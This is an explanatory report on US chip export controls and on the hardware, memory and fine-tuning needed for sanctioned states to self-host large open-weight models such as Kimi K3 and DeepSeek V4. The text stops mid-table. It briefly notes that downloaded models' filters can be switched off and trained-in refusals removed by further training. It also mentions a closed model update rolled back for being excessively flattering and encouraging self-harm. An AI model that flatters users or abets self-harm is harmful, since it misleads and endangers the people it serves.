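# Chip export controls and the self-hosting of large open-weight AI models by sanctioned states

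## What it means to host an open model, and which states the chip controls target

Chip export controls are government restrictions on selling advanced semiconductors to other countries. The United States introduced its current controls on AI chips in October 2022, chiefly against China, and has revised them many times since. They cover accelerators, the chips that do the calculations for AI models; the best known are Nvidia's. Russia, Iran, North Korea and some other states also cannot lawfully buy the most advanced accelerators without a licence, which Washington is unlikely to grant.

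The AI models that run on these chips are far easier to get. More than a dozen Chinese organisations publish powerful models for anyone to download, as Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, report, and so do some American and European ones. What they publish is the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and a model released this way is an open-weight model. Running one on hardware that the user controls is self-hosting. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, stood at a level that the best public closed model had reached 93 days earlier, by the reckoning of Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

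American export rules do little to restrict downloads of open models. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces the controls, drafted a control on model weights as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. The control applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and expressly excluded open-weight ones, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements. Any limit that export controls place on a sanctioned state's use of an open model therefore has to come through the hardware.

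### What a download gives a state

Someone who uses a closed model sends text to servers the developer controls and gets an answer back. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal to restrict access to models in proportion to their capability, the developer can then monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, detect odd activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse, and discontinue the model. The developer can do none of this with a downloaded copy.

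Developers train their models to refuse certain requests and usually add filters that screen inputs and outputs. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that whoever runs the software can switch the filters off. Trained-in refusals take more work, but further training removes them, and thousands of text models altered for that purpose already exist. Gaps in a model's knowledge are harder to repair. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, deleting harmful material from the training data resists later tampering ten times better than defences added after training. This might hinder a state that wants help with a pathogen, but it would hardly hinder one that wants to translate intercepted calls or sort police reports, since those tasks need ordinary language skills that no developer would filter out.

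The developer also can no longer track the model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes ways to mark a model or its output so that derivatives can be traced to their source, but says these marks are harder to maintain once the weights are public. If a ministry runs its copy on a closed network, outsiders have nothing to trace. The ministry's questions and documents also stay on that network, which may be the main reason for a police force or an army to host the model itself.

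The developer also cannot recall a model after publishing its weights. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and went back to the earlier version after outside testers found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it had published the weights. A site such as Hugging Face, where most open models are posted, can delete its copy, which stops casual users but does not affect a state that already has the files.

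A host that is independent of the developer also has to find and fix the model's flaws, including security holes, on its own.

### What the state must still supply

Meinhardt and colleagues write that users can run open models on any "sufficiently resourced infrastructure". To see how much "sufficiently" covers, suppose a clerk wants to translate a ten-page letter on an office laptop with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from the American company Meta.

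The "8B" stands for 8 billion *parameters*, the numbers set during training, commonly called weights. At 16 bits each they fill 16 gigabytes of memory, which is a lot for a laptop. *Quantisation* stores them in fewer bits, with some loss of accuracy; at 4 bits they fill 4 gigabytes. The model handles text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and the letter is about 7,000 tokens long. Running the finished model to produce the translation is *inference*. If the clerk's office first trained the model further on its own past translations to teach it the house terminology, that would be *fine-tuning*.

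For every token of the translation, the laptop has to read all 4 gigabytes of parameters from memory. If its memory delivers 100 gigabytes a second, the laptop can write at most 25 tokens a second, however fast its processor is. This is why accelerators use *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. The HBM on an Nvidia H200 delivers about 4,800 gigabytes a second. The United States has separate export controls on HBM.

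While it processes text, the model also keeps a running record of that text, called the *KV cache*. For this letter and this model, the cache takes up about one gigabyte, which is manageable for one clerk. If a hundred clerks each send a similar letter at the same moment, the caches take up about 90 gigabytes, more than twenty times the size of the quantised model.

The largest open models use a *mixture of experts* design, in which the developer divides most of the model into many blocks and each token passes through only a few of them. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion for any one token. It therefore needs about as much computation per token as a much smaller model, but all 2.8 trillion parameters have to sit in memory because the next token may use different blocks. Even at 4 bits each, they need about 1.4 terabytes, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1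 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), a news item on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The article adds that being able to download a model is very different from being able to run it locally. No single accelerator has that much memory, so the host needs a group of them connected by fast links, with steady electricity and cooling.

Hosting an open model also requires skilled staff. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) draws on a survey of about 1,400 developers, of whom 27% named the cost of computing as an obstacle to using open models, 24% maintenance, 23% the complexity of deployment and 22% the lack of specialised support. Open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla attributes to tooling rather than model quality. The survey covered software developers in general. Hardware presumably ranks higher for a state agency under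 embargo, but the agency would still face the other difficulties after obtaining chips.

### Which states the controls target

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists countries under a US arms embargo as Country Group D:5. The group had 22 members in January 2025, including China, Russia, Belarus, Iran and North Korea. In February, BIS (2026) recorded that Cambodia had since left the group. Exporters need a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to any D:5 country, and BIS reviews applications under a presumption of denial. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (BIS, 2026) confirms that the licence requirement also applies to any firm with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the firm operates, so these firms cannot legally avoid it by buying chips abroad.

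The states differ in what else they may buy.

**China** faces limits on particular chips, chipmaking machines, and particular buyers. It is also the only D:5 country for which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has eased its chip licensing policy. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, provides for case-by-case review of exports to China and Macau for chips up to roughly the level of the Nvidia H200, if the exporter meets a list of conditions. Faster chips remain under the presumption of denial. Chinese buyers that BIS has not blacklisted can get most ordinary computing equipment, and China has its own accelerator maker, Huawei.

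**Russia and Belarus** are under a broad technology embargo. The regulation, *§ 746.8 Sanctions against Russia and Belarus* (eCFR), requires exporters to get a licence for every item on the Commerce Control List, the US catalogue of goods, software and know-how with possible military uses. The list includes most servers and network equipment as well as accelerators. Further schedules add industrial goods, luxury goods and several kinds of business software. BIS's policy is to deny applications, but it reviews a few categories case by case, such as humanitarian supplies, flight safety and the local subsidiaries of American or allied companies.

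**Iran and North Korea** are under a near-total embargo. The main restriction on Iran is a comprehensive ban on trade and investment, run by the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has its own licence requirements. Under eCFR's *§ 746.7 Iran*, it reviews applications case by case only on humanitarian grounds or for the safety of civil aviation, and generally denies the rest. The BIS rule for North Korea, *§ 746.4 North Korea*, requires a licence for everything except food and medicine, whereas the Russian rules list the items that need one. Some other goods for North Korea can get case-by-case review, but advanced AI chips still face the presumption of denial that applies to all countries in group D:5.

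Nvidia has its chips made in Taiwan, so a rule covering only goods shipped from the United States would miss many of them. BIS therefore uses foreign direct product rules, which extend US control to certain goods that factories abroad make with American technology. It has separate rules of this kind for Russia and Belarus and for Iran.

Buyers in Beijing and Tehran face the same presumption for an accelerator faster than the H200, but a Chinese agency can lawfully buy slower ones, along with servers, cables and spare parts, and can also turn to Huawei. An Iranian agency has to break or evade US law to get nearly all of that equipment if it contains US technology. The law is only a rough guide to what a state has, since smugglers supply some of these markets.

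### Four questions

Whether the controls "work" against self-hosting is too vague a question to answer. It helps to split it up:

1. Can the state run one copy of a large open model, with all its weights loaded in memory?
2. Can it run many copies, enough for heavy use across a government?
3. Can it retrain the model for its own purposes?
4. Can it keep up as new models grow?

A state may be able to do one of these but not another, because each uses hardware differently.

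Running one copy of a model requires a fixed amount of memory. Suppose a state tries to buy 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, an older type with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and the controls stop 99 out of every 100. The 100 chips that get through have 8 terabytes of memory in total, more than enough for one copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Controls can therefore succeed by the share of chips they keep out, which is probably the measure their designers would choose, and still not stop the state from running a copy.

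Running many copies of a model has no such threshold. The number of chips needed rises with the amount of text processed, as does the size of the KV cache. An intelligence unit that summarises a few hundred documents a day may use the same model as a ministry that wants to screen every message sent in a large city, but the ministry would need far more chips.

Retraining demands more of the hardware than inference does, but only while it runs. The usual method stores several extra numbers for each parameter it changes, and the chips must constantly exchange results, so both memory and the links between chips matter. Methods that change only a small part of the model are less demanding. Because retraining is temporary, a state could in principle do it once on rented machines in another country and bring the finished weights home. Renting abroad is no solution for processing secret files every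 day. Retraining also takes skill, and 18% of the developers in Mozilla's survey named fine-tuning or customising as a difficulty.

A sanctioned state's ability to keep up depends on how model design changes. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, had 405 billion parameters and used all of them for every token. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from November 2026, has nearly seven times as many parameters to store but uses only about a quarter as many per token. Meinhardt and colleagues connect the Chinese preference for mixture-of-experts models with the shortage of computing power that the export controls caused. If that is right, the controls have encouraged a design that needs less arithmetic and more memory, and a state with a fixed stock of old servers may not have enough memory to run the next good model.

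A state that keeps its old model falls further behind the closed frontier simply because time passes. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind a month later. The gap is larger in hacking and cyber defence, which interest most of these governments. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the top open model at least six months behind. A state that relies on downloaded models also needs developers to keep publishing them. Beijing's support has contributed substantially to the supply of Chinese open models, and Meinhardt and colleagues see no guarantee that this support will continue.

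## Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4: the hardware one running copy needs

Running one copy of a model requires memory for the weights, the KV cache and the serving software's working space. The weights use by far the most. Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI, and DeepSeek V4, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, are good examples for calculating the total because both are large and their makers have published the dimensions of nearly every part.

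Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. The accompanying page, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which followed in November, has the same total and active parameter counts, so the calculations for K3's weights should give about the same results for it.

### The memory sum

Moonshot trained K3 to work with most of its parameters at 4 bits each. If all of them were stored that way, the model would take up 1.4 terabytes, but Hyperstack, a cloud company that rents out accelerators, downloaded it and measured 1.561 terabytes. Part of the difference comes from the 4-bit format, which attaches an 8-bit scaling factor to every group of 32 parameters and so raises the average to 4.25 bits. The rest comes from parts that Moonshot left at 16 bits. According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, a profile of the model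 by a research firm that tests AI chips, these include the attention layers, which relate each token to the earlier text, and each layer's two "shared" experts, which process every token.

K3's published dimensions account for nearly all of its file size. The model chooses among 896 experts in each of 92 layers. Each expert has about 33 million parameters, for a total of 2.72 trillion, which take up 1,446 gigabytes at 4.25 bits per parameter. The remaining parameters, about 55 billion, take up 111 gigabytes at 16 bits each. The combined size is within 4 gigabytes of the file size Hyperstack measured.

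K3's cache is small for a model of this size. In 69 of its 93 layers, the model keeps a summary that stays the same size however long the text is. The other 24 layers each store about 576 numbers for every token. At 8 bits per number, that is 14 kilobytes per token, so the cache takes up 1.4 gigabytes for a case file of 100,000 tokens and about 14 gigabytes for a text at the model's limit of about a million tokens.

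For the working space, vessl's *Kimi-K3-W4AFP8*, a repackaged version of K3, sets aside 15% of the chips' memory. The whole sum for 16 Nvidia H200 chips, with 141 gigabytes each, then looks like this:

- total memory: 2,256 GB
- less working space: 338 GB
- less weights: 1,561 GB
- left for caches: 357 GB

In theory, that is enough room for more than 200 of those case files at once, but the practical limit can be far lower. The fastest arrangement for a single user splits every layer across all the chips. Each chip must then hold its own copy of the growing cache, which leaves room for about 16 case files. Other arrangements avoid the copies but can slow down each user's answer.

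DeepSeek released two V4 models on 24 April 2026. According to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and V4-Flash has 284 billion, 13 billion of them active. At 4 bits (half a byte) per parameter, they would take up 800 and 142 gigabytes. *Massive Scale and Efficiency Architecture*, a short summary of the release, lists the actual files at 865 and 160 gigabytes. They are larger because DeepSeek keeps most of the parts outside the experts at 8 bits. The 13 August update to V4-Pro adds a module that speeds up text generation, and DeepSeek lists that version at 1.7 trillion parameters.

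The table divides each file's size by the memory of a single chip, for four Nvidia models. The H100, H200 and H20 belong to the older Hopper generation, and the B300 belongs to the newer Blackwell generation. Nvidia designed the H20, which has slower arithmetic, for sale in China, and the table uses its original 96-gigabyte version. The first figure in each cell is the number of chips needed to hold the weights alone, and the second is the number of standard eight-chip servers.

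| Model and size of weights | H100 (80 GB) | H200 (141 GB) | H20 (96 GB) | B300 (288 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, 1,561 GB | 20 chips, 3 servers | 12 chips, 2 servers | 17 chips, 3 servers | 6 chips, 1 server |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, 865 GB | 11 chips, 2 servers | 7 chips, 1 server | 10 chips, 2 servers | 4 chips, 1 server |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, 160 GB | 2 chips, 1 server | 2 chips, 1 server | 2 chips, 1 server | 1 chip, 1 server |

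Two H20 servers have 25 gigabytes too little memory to hold K3. Two H100s can hold V4-Flash but have no memory left over, so actually running it would take at least a third H100.

Hosts have mostly used more chips than the minimum. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the team behind a widely used free program for serving models, recommends eight Nvidia B300s, eight AMD MI355Xs or at least 16 Nvidia B200s. A B200 has 180 gigabytes of memory by GMI Cloud's figures, so eight of them have only 1,440. Hyperstack serves K3 on 32 H100s, in four servers, for $64 an hour, or about $560,000 a year, though it notes that the H100 is not on the official list of supported chips. The table suggests that 24 H100s would be enough, but K3's 896 experts divide evenly among 16 or 32 chips and not among 24, which may be why Hyperstack used a fourth server. Nvidia's instructions for the H200 also call for 32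 chips, but vessl ran K3 on 16.

Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators for Kimi K3. That advice suits a company with paying customers, but a ministry that wants one copy does not need to follow it. For DeepSeek V4-Pro, Nvidia has verified a set-up with four GB300s, the version of the B300 that it sells in racks of 72.

Electricity is a minor obstacle at this scale. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) puts the power draw of a B200 at 2.17 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other overhead. Sixteen B200s therefore need about 35 kilowatts.

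### Why memory speed limits how fast a model writes

All of K3's parameters must be in memory, but the amount of arithmetic per token depends only on the active ones. Each active parameter takes one multiplication and one addition, so K3 needs about 208 billion operations per token. An H100 can perform close to 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the arithmetic alone would take about a fifth of a millisecond.

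K3's speed is limited by how fast the chips can read its parameters from memory. If all 104 billion active parameters were stored at 4 bits each, the chips would have to read 52 gigabytes for each token. They actually read 137 gigabytes, because Moonshot left some parts of the model at 16 bits. Those parts take up 111 gigabytes, and the experts used for each token add another 26. An H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes a second, so it takes about 200 times as long to read its share of the parameters as to do its share of the calculations. Adding chips shortens both times but doesn't change the ratio.

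The H20 is a better chip for serving one user than its arithmetic speed suggests. It has about a seventh of the H100's arithmetic speed, but it has more memory and reads from it faster, at roughly 4,000 gigabytes a second.

By the same calculation, a server without accelerators whose ordinary memory delivers 500 gigabytes a second can generate at most about 10 tokens a second for one user, using the 52-gigabyte figure. With the 137-gigabyte figure, the limit is 4 tokens a second, which is slower than most people read.

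Real systems fall well short of these limits. Sixteen GB300s can together read about 128,000 gigabytes a second from memory, enough for over 900 tokens a second from K3, but vLLM measured 118 tokens a second for a single user. Much of the extra time probably goes on exchanging results between chips and starting thousands of small steps one after another. Most of vLLM's improvements are meant to reduce these two delays.

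*Speculative decoding* gets around the reading limit. A small extra model guesses the next several tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass, so it may get several tokens from reading its weights once. A guessing model that the company Inferact trained for K3 raised the speed from 118 to 370 tokens a second. The gain depends on how predictable the text is. The vLLM project counted about 4.7 accepted tokens per step on coding and 2.6 on creative writing. Inferact has published the guessing model, so a self-hosting state can download it along with K3.

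### Batching, and what each chip can deliver

A server generating text for one user leaves nearly all its arithmetic capacity idle. *Batching* uses that capacity by processing many users' requests together. At each step, the server reads each parameter once and applies it to the next token of every request that needs that parameter.

In a mixture-of-experts model, serving more users at once reduces the data read per token only gradually, because different tokens use different experts. If K3's experts were selected at random for each token, eight users would need about 13% of the experts at each step, and the server would read 38 gigabytes per token written, compared with 137 for one user. With 64 users, it would need 68% of the experts and read 17 gigabytes per token. With 256, it would read nearly the entire model at each step, or 6 gigabytes per token.

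The hardware supplier OpenZeka measured this on a single server of eight B300s, with very short prompts and answers. With only a few users, each got about 105 tokens a second. With 64 users, each got about 28, while the server's total rose to about 1,800.

Sixteen H200s, an older chip, can serve a small office. In vessl's test, K3 wrote 278 tokens a second on them for eight users, which is 24 million tokens a day, or the length of about 3,400 ten-page letters. Each user received about 43 tokens a second while the answer was coming. The cloud company Lambda did little better with 16 newer B200s, which wrote 298 tokens a second for 32 users, or about 9 each. Lambda's prompts were five times as long, so the two tests do not compare the chips fairly. Software was also a reason for the B200s' result. Lambda put half of K3's layers on each server, and Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report in *AgentX*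 that until recently vLLM could not combine this arrangement with speculative decoding. They say this made the B200 perform very badly on K3.

SemiAnalysis runs a continuous series of public tests called InferenceX. Its *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* compares chips at a fixed speed of 50 tokens a second per user. In August 2026 a GB300 handled 8,047 tokens a second, a B300 6,083, a B200 3,976 and an MI355X 1,622. These totals include the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes. The test replays recorded sessions of an AI coding agent, which sends the whole history of its work with every request. Quilici and colleagues give a median of 88,000 tokens in and 413 out in the V4-Pro runs, and the server already has most of the input in its cache. At that ratio, a B300 running K3 writes fewer than 30 tokens a second.

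A simpler test, with about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, is closer to summarising a document. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200* reports 2,742 tokens a second per chip, counting both input and output, when each user gets 75 a second, and 208 when each user gets 200. About a ninth of the total is output, so the chip writes about 300 tokens a second in the first case and 23 in the second. An agency that can process its documents overnight therefore gets far more from the same chip than one that wants instant replies.

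The H200 runs V4-Pro reasonably well at modest speeds. With equal amounts of input and output, it handled 370 tokens a second per chip when each user got 13 tokens a second, and 311 when each user got 26, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T — H200 vs MI300X*. Throughput on AMD's older MI300X fell from 263 to 81 over the same range.

### How much software alone can add

Throughput figures go out of date quickly, even on unchanged hardware. Shan and colleagues tracked V4-Pro for its first six weeks. On the B200, tokens processed per unit of electricity rose about 1.7-fold. On the B300, throughput tripled in less than a week. The MI355X improved more than a hundredfold in a month, but it started at one or two tokens a second per user because AMD's software for the new model barely worked.

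AMD's results also show how much a chip's performance depends on its software. On K3, the MI355X reached about a quarter of the B300's throughput in August. On the August version of V4-Pro, the two were nearly level, with 22,685 tokens a second for AMD and 21,984 for Nvidia at 128 tokens a second per user, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Chip comparison*. The hardware was the same in both tests, so most of the difference must come from how well programmers had optimized each model for it.

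This matters to sanctioned states because the chips they are most likely to have are old. Nvidia reports that its GB300 racks deliver up to 15 times the H200's throughput per megawatt on V4-Pro, and up to 80 times on K3. Nvidia has a commercial interest in promoting its newer chips, but much of the difference between the two figures is probably due to software. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* attributes the poor performance of Hopper chips such as the H200 on K3 to the model's size and to a lack of interest. K3 needs specially tuned programs for Hopper, and neither vLLM's maintainers nor Nvidia had focused on writing them.

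A state could hire people to write these routines, or wait for someone else to. Shikhar Mishra, an independent programmer, has already adapted one of K3's core routines to the H100 and published the result. Chip controls don't stop states from downloading such improvements for free.

The software that runs a new model can also be faulty at release. When V4-Pro came out, Nvidia's serving program could not handle one of the model's dimensions and stopped with an error. Nvidia's engineers removed the check that raised the error, but the program then produced corrupted text on its default settings for more than a week, until SemiAnalysis found and fixed the fault. An agency on a closed network would have had to notice the fault by itself.

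### Gaming cards, desktops and ordinary servers

Any machine with enough memory can hold the weights, even without data-centre chips, but whether the model is usable depends on how fast the machine can read them from memory.

Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 gigabytes of memory. K3's weights would need 49 of these cards, joined by links much slower than those in an accelerator server, and V4-Flash's would need five. A single card suits models with a few tens of billions of parameters. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in August 2025 that the best open models of that size matched the benchmark scores of the best models from six to twelve months earlier. It warned that the real lag could be longer because developers of small models may tune them to the benchmarks. The estimate predates K3 and V4, and the best models have improved a lot since, but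 it suggests that a state with no accelerators could fall back on small models run on gaming cards.

V4-Flash is the easiest of the three large models to host. It fits entirely in the memory of an ordinary 256-gigabyte server. Generating each token requires reading between 6.5 and 13 gigabytes, so a memory bandwidth of 500 gigabytes a second limits Flash to between about 40 and 75 tokens a second. *Massive Scale and Efficiency Architecture* suggests that even a 128-gigabyte machine might run Flash after further quantisation, by loading experts as needed, but reports no test. The parameters would have to shrink to about 3 bits each.

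Two expensive desktop computers could hold V4-Pro's 865 gigabytes. Apple's 2025 Mac Studio came with up to 512 gigabytes of memory, which it can read at about 800 gigabytes a second. With half the layers on each machine, the pair could generate at most about 20 tokens a second for one user, because V4-Pro has to read roughly 38 gigabytes per token.

The most promising cheap way to run K3 is to split it between a server's ordinary memory and an accelerator. KTransformers, a program from Tsinghua University in Beijing, keeps the experts in ordinary memory and puts the parts that every token uses on the accelerator. This suits K3 well because its always-used parts take up 111 gigabytes, which fit on a single H200 and can be read in 23 milliseconds. For each token, the ordinary memory then has to deliver only 26 gigabytes of experts, which takes 52 milliseconds at 500 gigabytes a second. That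 allows about 13 tokens a second, more than three times what the same server could do without the accelerator. The server would need over 1.5 terabytes of ordinary memory, which is expensive, but it would not need a rack of accelerators.

Real systems are unlikely to reach that ceiling. In February 2025, KTransformers' developers reported 9 to 14 tokens a second for DeepSeek's then-flagship 671-billion-parameter model on a server with 382 gigabytes of ordinary memory and one gaming graphics card. K3 seems more likely to run at fewer than 10 tokens a second, because for each token it reads about twice as much data from ordinary memory as that model did, and far more from the accelerator's memory.

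Such machines are slow to process long inputs. A model can process all the tokens of a prompt together, so its speed is limited by arithmetic, which ordinary processors do slowly. An 88,000-token request to K3 takes about 18 quadrillion operations. At a sustained 10 trillion operations a second, a processor would need half an hour before the model could produce its first word, though software can shift part of the work to the accelerator. A ten-page letter would take about two and a half minutes. These delays might be tolerable for an analyst with a few important documents but impractical for a coding agent, which sends a long request every few seconds.

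Further quantisation would reduce the memory K3 needs. A user on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page asked about running a "slightly quantized" K3 with one terabyte of ordinary memory and two 32-gigabyte cards. To fit, the experts' weights would have to be stored at less than 3 bits each.

Some rounding causes little measurable loss of quality. vessl converted K3's experts to a coarser 4-bit format, with one scaling factor for every 128 parameters instead of every 32, and output rose by 18%. The converted model scored 92.9 on a test of graduate-level science, against 93.5 for the original, and 56.9 on a scientific programming test, against 58.7. The differences on all four tests that vessl ran were within the margin of error, but that margin was as wide as 7.7 points on the smallest test, so the tests could have missed a modest loss. Moonshot also trained K3 to tolerate rounding to 4 bits, but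 not to 3 or 2. Quality generally drops faster below 4 bits, so a state that rounds K3 further to fit it on a smaller machine may get a worse model than if it had run a smaller one at full quality.

### Smaller caches, larger models

DeepSeek instead saved memory by shrinking the cache, and left the weights large. DeepSeek reports that with a context of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 10% of the cache and 27% of the arithmetic per token that its predecessor V3.2 needs, and V4-Flash needs 7% of the cache and 10% of the arithmetic.

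The saving comes from merging several tokens into one stored entry. In a conventional model, every layer stores a separate entry for each token of the text. Most of V4-Pro's 61 layers alternate between two methods that SemiAnalysis describes. The first, Compressed Sparse Attention, merges every four tokens into one entry, and the layer uses only the 1,024 entries that seem most relevant to a small index. The second, Heavily Compressed Attention, merges every 128 tokens into one entry and uses all the entries. Both methods also keep the latest 128 tokens unmerged to preserve the full detail of recent text.

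Merging cuts the number of entries to about an eighth, averaged over the two kinds of layer. V4's entries are also slightly smaller than V3.2's, which helps bring the total size down to a tenth. The index reduces arithmetic but not storage, because any entry may become relevant later.

V3.2's cache for a million tokens would take up about 70 gigabytes at 16 bits per number, and V4-Pro's about 7. Meanwhile, the weights grew from about 690 gigabytes to 865. V4-Pro therefore needs more memory than V3.2 to serve one user with a context that long, but less to serve three at once. The new design reduces the memory needed to serve many such users but increases the minimum needed to run a single copy, which is roughly the opposite of what a state with very few chips would want.

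V4-Pro has 2.4 times as many parameters as V3.2, but its file is only a quarter larger because DeepSeek stored the experts' weights at 4 bits instead of 8. Developers will find it hard to halve the precision again, for the same reason that hosts should hesitate to go below 4 bits.

Once a server has enough memory for the weights, adding more increases its cache capacity by a larger percentage than its total memory. In one test by Quilici and colleagues, eight B300s had room for about 43 million tokens of V4-Pro's cache, and eight B200s had room for 22 million. The B300s have only 60% more memory in total, but the weights take up the same 865 gigabytes on both.

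Moonshot's models have grown while the number of bits per weight has stayed the same. The earlier Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters, most of them already stored at 4 bits, and needs about 640 gigabytes of memory, according to vLLM's *Kimi K2.6*. It runs on one server with eight H200s, while K3 and K3.1 Pro each need two such servers. K3.1 Pro stores its cache more compactly, according to vLLM, but a state with only one H200 server still lacks the memory to hold the model's weights.

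## Adapting a trillion-parameter model: the cost of fine-tuning

A state that can run Kimi K3 may still want to change it. The model may handle a minority language badly, make mistakes with an agency's own codes and report formats, or refuse certain requests. Staff can often get around these problems by putting instructions and examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning builds the change into the model, and on narrow tasks it can help a lot. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes training DeepSeek V4 to turn written problems in areas such as scheduling and transport into programs that solve them. V4-Pro's average score rose from 70.2% to 77.3%. The smaller V4-Flash rose from 60.5% to 71.8%, slightly above V4-Pro's score before fine-tuning. A state without enough memory for V4-Pro could make up some of the difference by fine-tuning V4-Flash, if it has good training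 data for the task.

### Full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning can change every parameter. For each batch of examples, the chips calculate a *gradient*, which gives the direction in which each parameter should move to make the desired answers more likely. A program called an optimiser then decides how large a step to take. The usual one, Adam, keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on spreading this load over many chips, counts 16 bytes per parameter:

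- 2 bytes for the parameter at 16 bits
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a more exact, 32-bit copy of the parameter
- 8 bytes for Adam's two averages

The exact copy is necessary because each training step changes the weights only slightly. Near 0.5, neighbouring 16-bit numbers are about 0.0005 apart, so adding 0.0001 to a weight has no effect after rounding, however many times the optimiser repeats it.

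At 16 bytes per parameter, Kimi K3 needs about 45 terabytes of memory, the capacity of 560 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. DeepSeek V4-Pro needs about 26 terabytes, or 320 H100s. Neither figure includes memory for *activations*, the intermediate results the chips need to calculate the gradients.

Real set-ups need somewhat more chips than the 16-byte rule suggests. Jiang (2026), in *Optimizing Reinforcement Learning at Trillion-Parameter Scale*, puts the minimum for training all of Kimi K2's 1.04 trillion parameters at 256 A100s, an older Nvidia chip that also has 80 gigabytes of memory, whereas the rule gives 208. The same margin would raise K3's total to nearly 700 chips.

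Newer optimisers and number formats lower the total memory needed. Lion and Muon keep one average per parameter instead of two. *M+Adam* (2026) replaces the 32-bit copy of each parameter with an 8-bit one, but adds a third average to keep training stable. *FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) stores the averages at 8 bits each and replaces the 32-bit copy with an 8-bit correction to the 16-bit parameter. It can also discard each gradient as soon as the optimiser has used it, though not when training adds up gradients over several batches.

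| Method | Bytes per parameter | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, usual set-up | 16 | 560 H100s | 320 H100s |
| Lion or Muon | 12 | 420 | 240 |
| *M+Adam*, 8-bit copy | 9 | 315 | 180 |
| Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues | 7 | 245 | 140 |
| The same, discarding gradients early | 5 | 175 | 100 |

Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues found no measurable loss of quality, but the language model they fine-tuned had 8 billion parameters. It is uncertain whether such savings would also preserve quality in a model 350 times that size.

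### Moving the load to ordinary memory

The optimiser's data can also sit in a server's ordinary memory. Feng and Bertoncini (2026), in *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3*, describe how their company, Applied Compute, fully fine-tunes K3 this way. The accelerators hold the 16-bit parameters (5.6 terabytes), while ordinary memory holds the 32-bit copy and two averages shortened to 16 bits (22.4 terabytes in total).

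Twelve eight-chip H100 servers with 2 terabytes of ordinary memory each would have just enough room. That is 96 accelerators instead of 560, although long texts would probably require more. Activations can use a lot of memory. Feng and Bertoncini saved about 90 gigabytes per chip by rewriting one small function inside K3's experts. Each full checkpoint, a saved copy from which training can resume, is about 28 terabytes, and writing one to shared storage at the speeds they observed would take 75 to 90 minutes.

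On a single server, the same approach works only for much smaller models. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MegaTrain*, trained models of up to 120 billion parameters on one H200 with 1.5 terabytes of ordinary memory. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *OOM*, trained a 122-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on four H100s. *Horizon-LM* (2026) concludes that ordinary memory is the real limit for a single machine. At 12 bytes per parameter, V4-Flash would need about 3.4 terabytes of ordinary memory, which a large server can hold, and K3 would need 34 terabytes.

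This weakens the controls somewhat, because the US restrictions on HBM do not cover ordinary memory. Even a state that has to smuggle ordinary memory, such as Iran, is looking for a much more common product than an H100.

### Adapters

Most fine-tuning doesn't need to change every parameter. *Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, leaves the original parameters as they are and trains a small addition called an adapter. A model stores its parameters in tables of numbers called matrices. For each matrix W, LoRA uses

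W′ = W + (α/r) × BA

where B is a tall, narrow matrix with r columns, A is a short, wide one with r rows, and α is a fixed scaling number. The *rank*, r, determines how many numbers the adapter has. Suppose W has three rows and three columns, r and α are both 1, B is the column (1, 0, 2) and A is the row (0.1, 0.2, 0). Multiplying them gives a full table of changes:

| | | |
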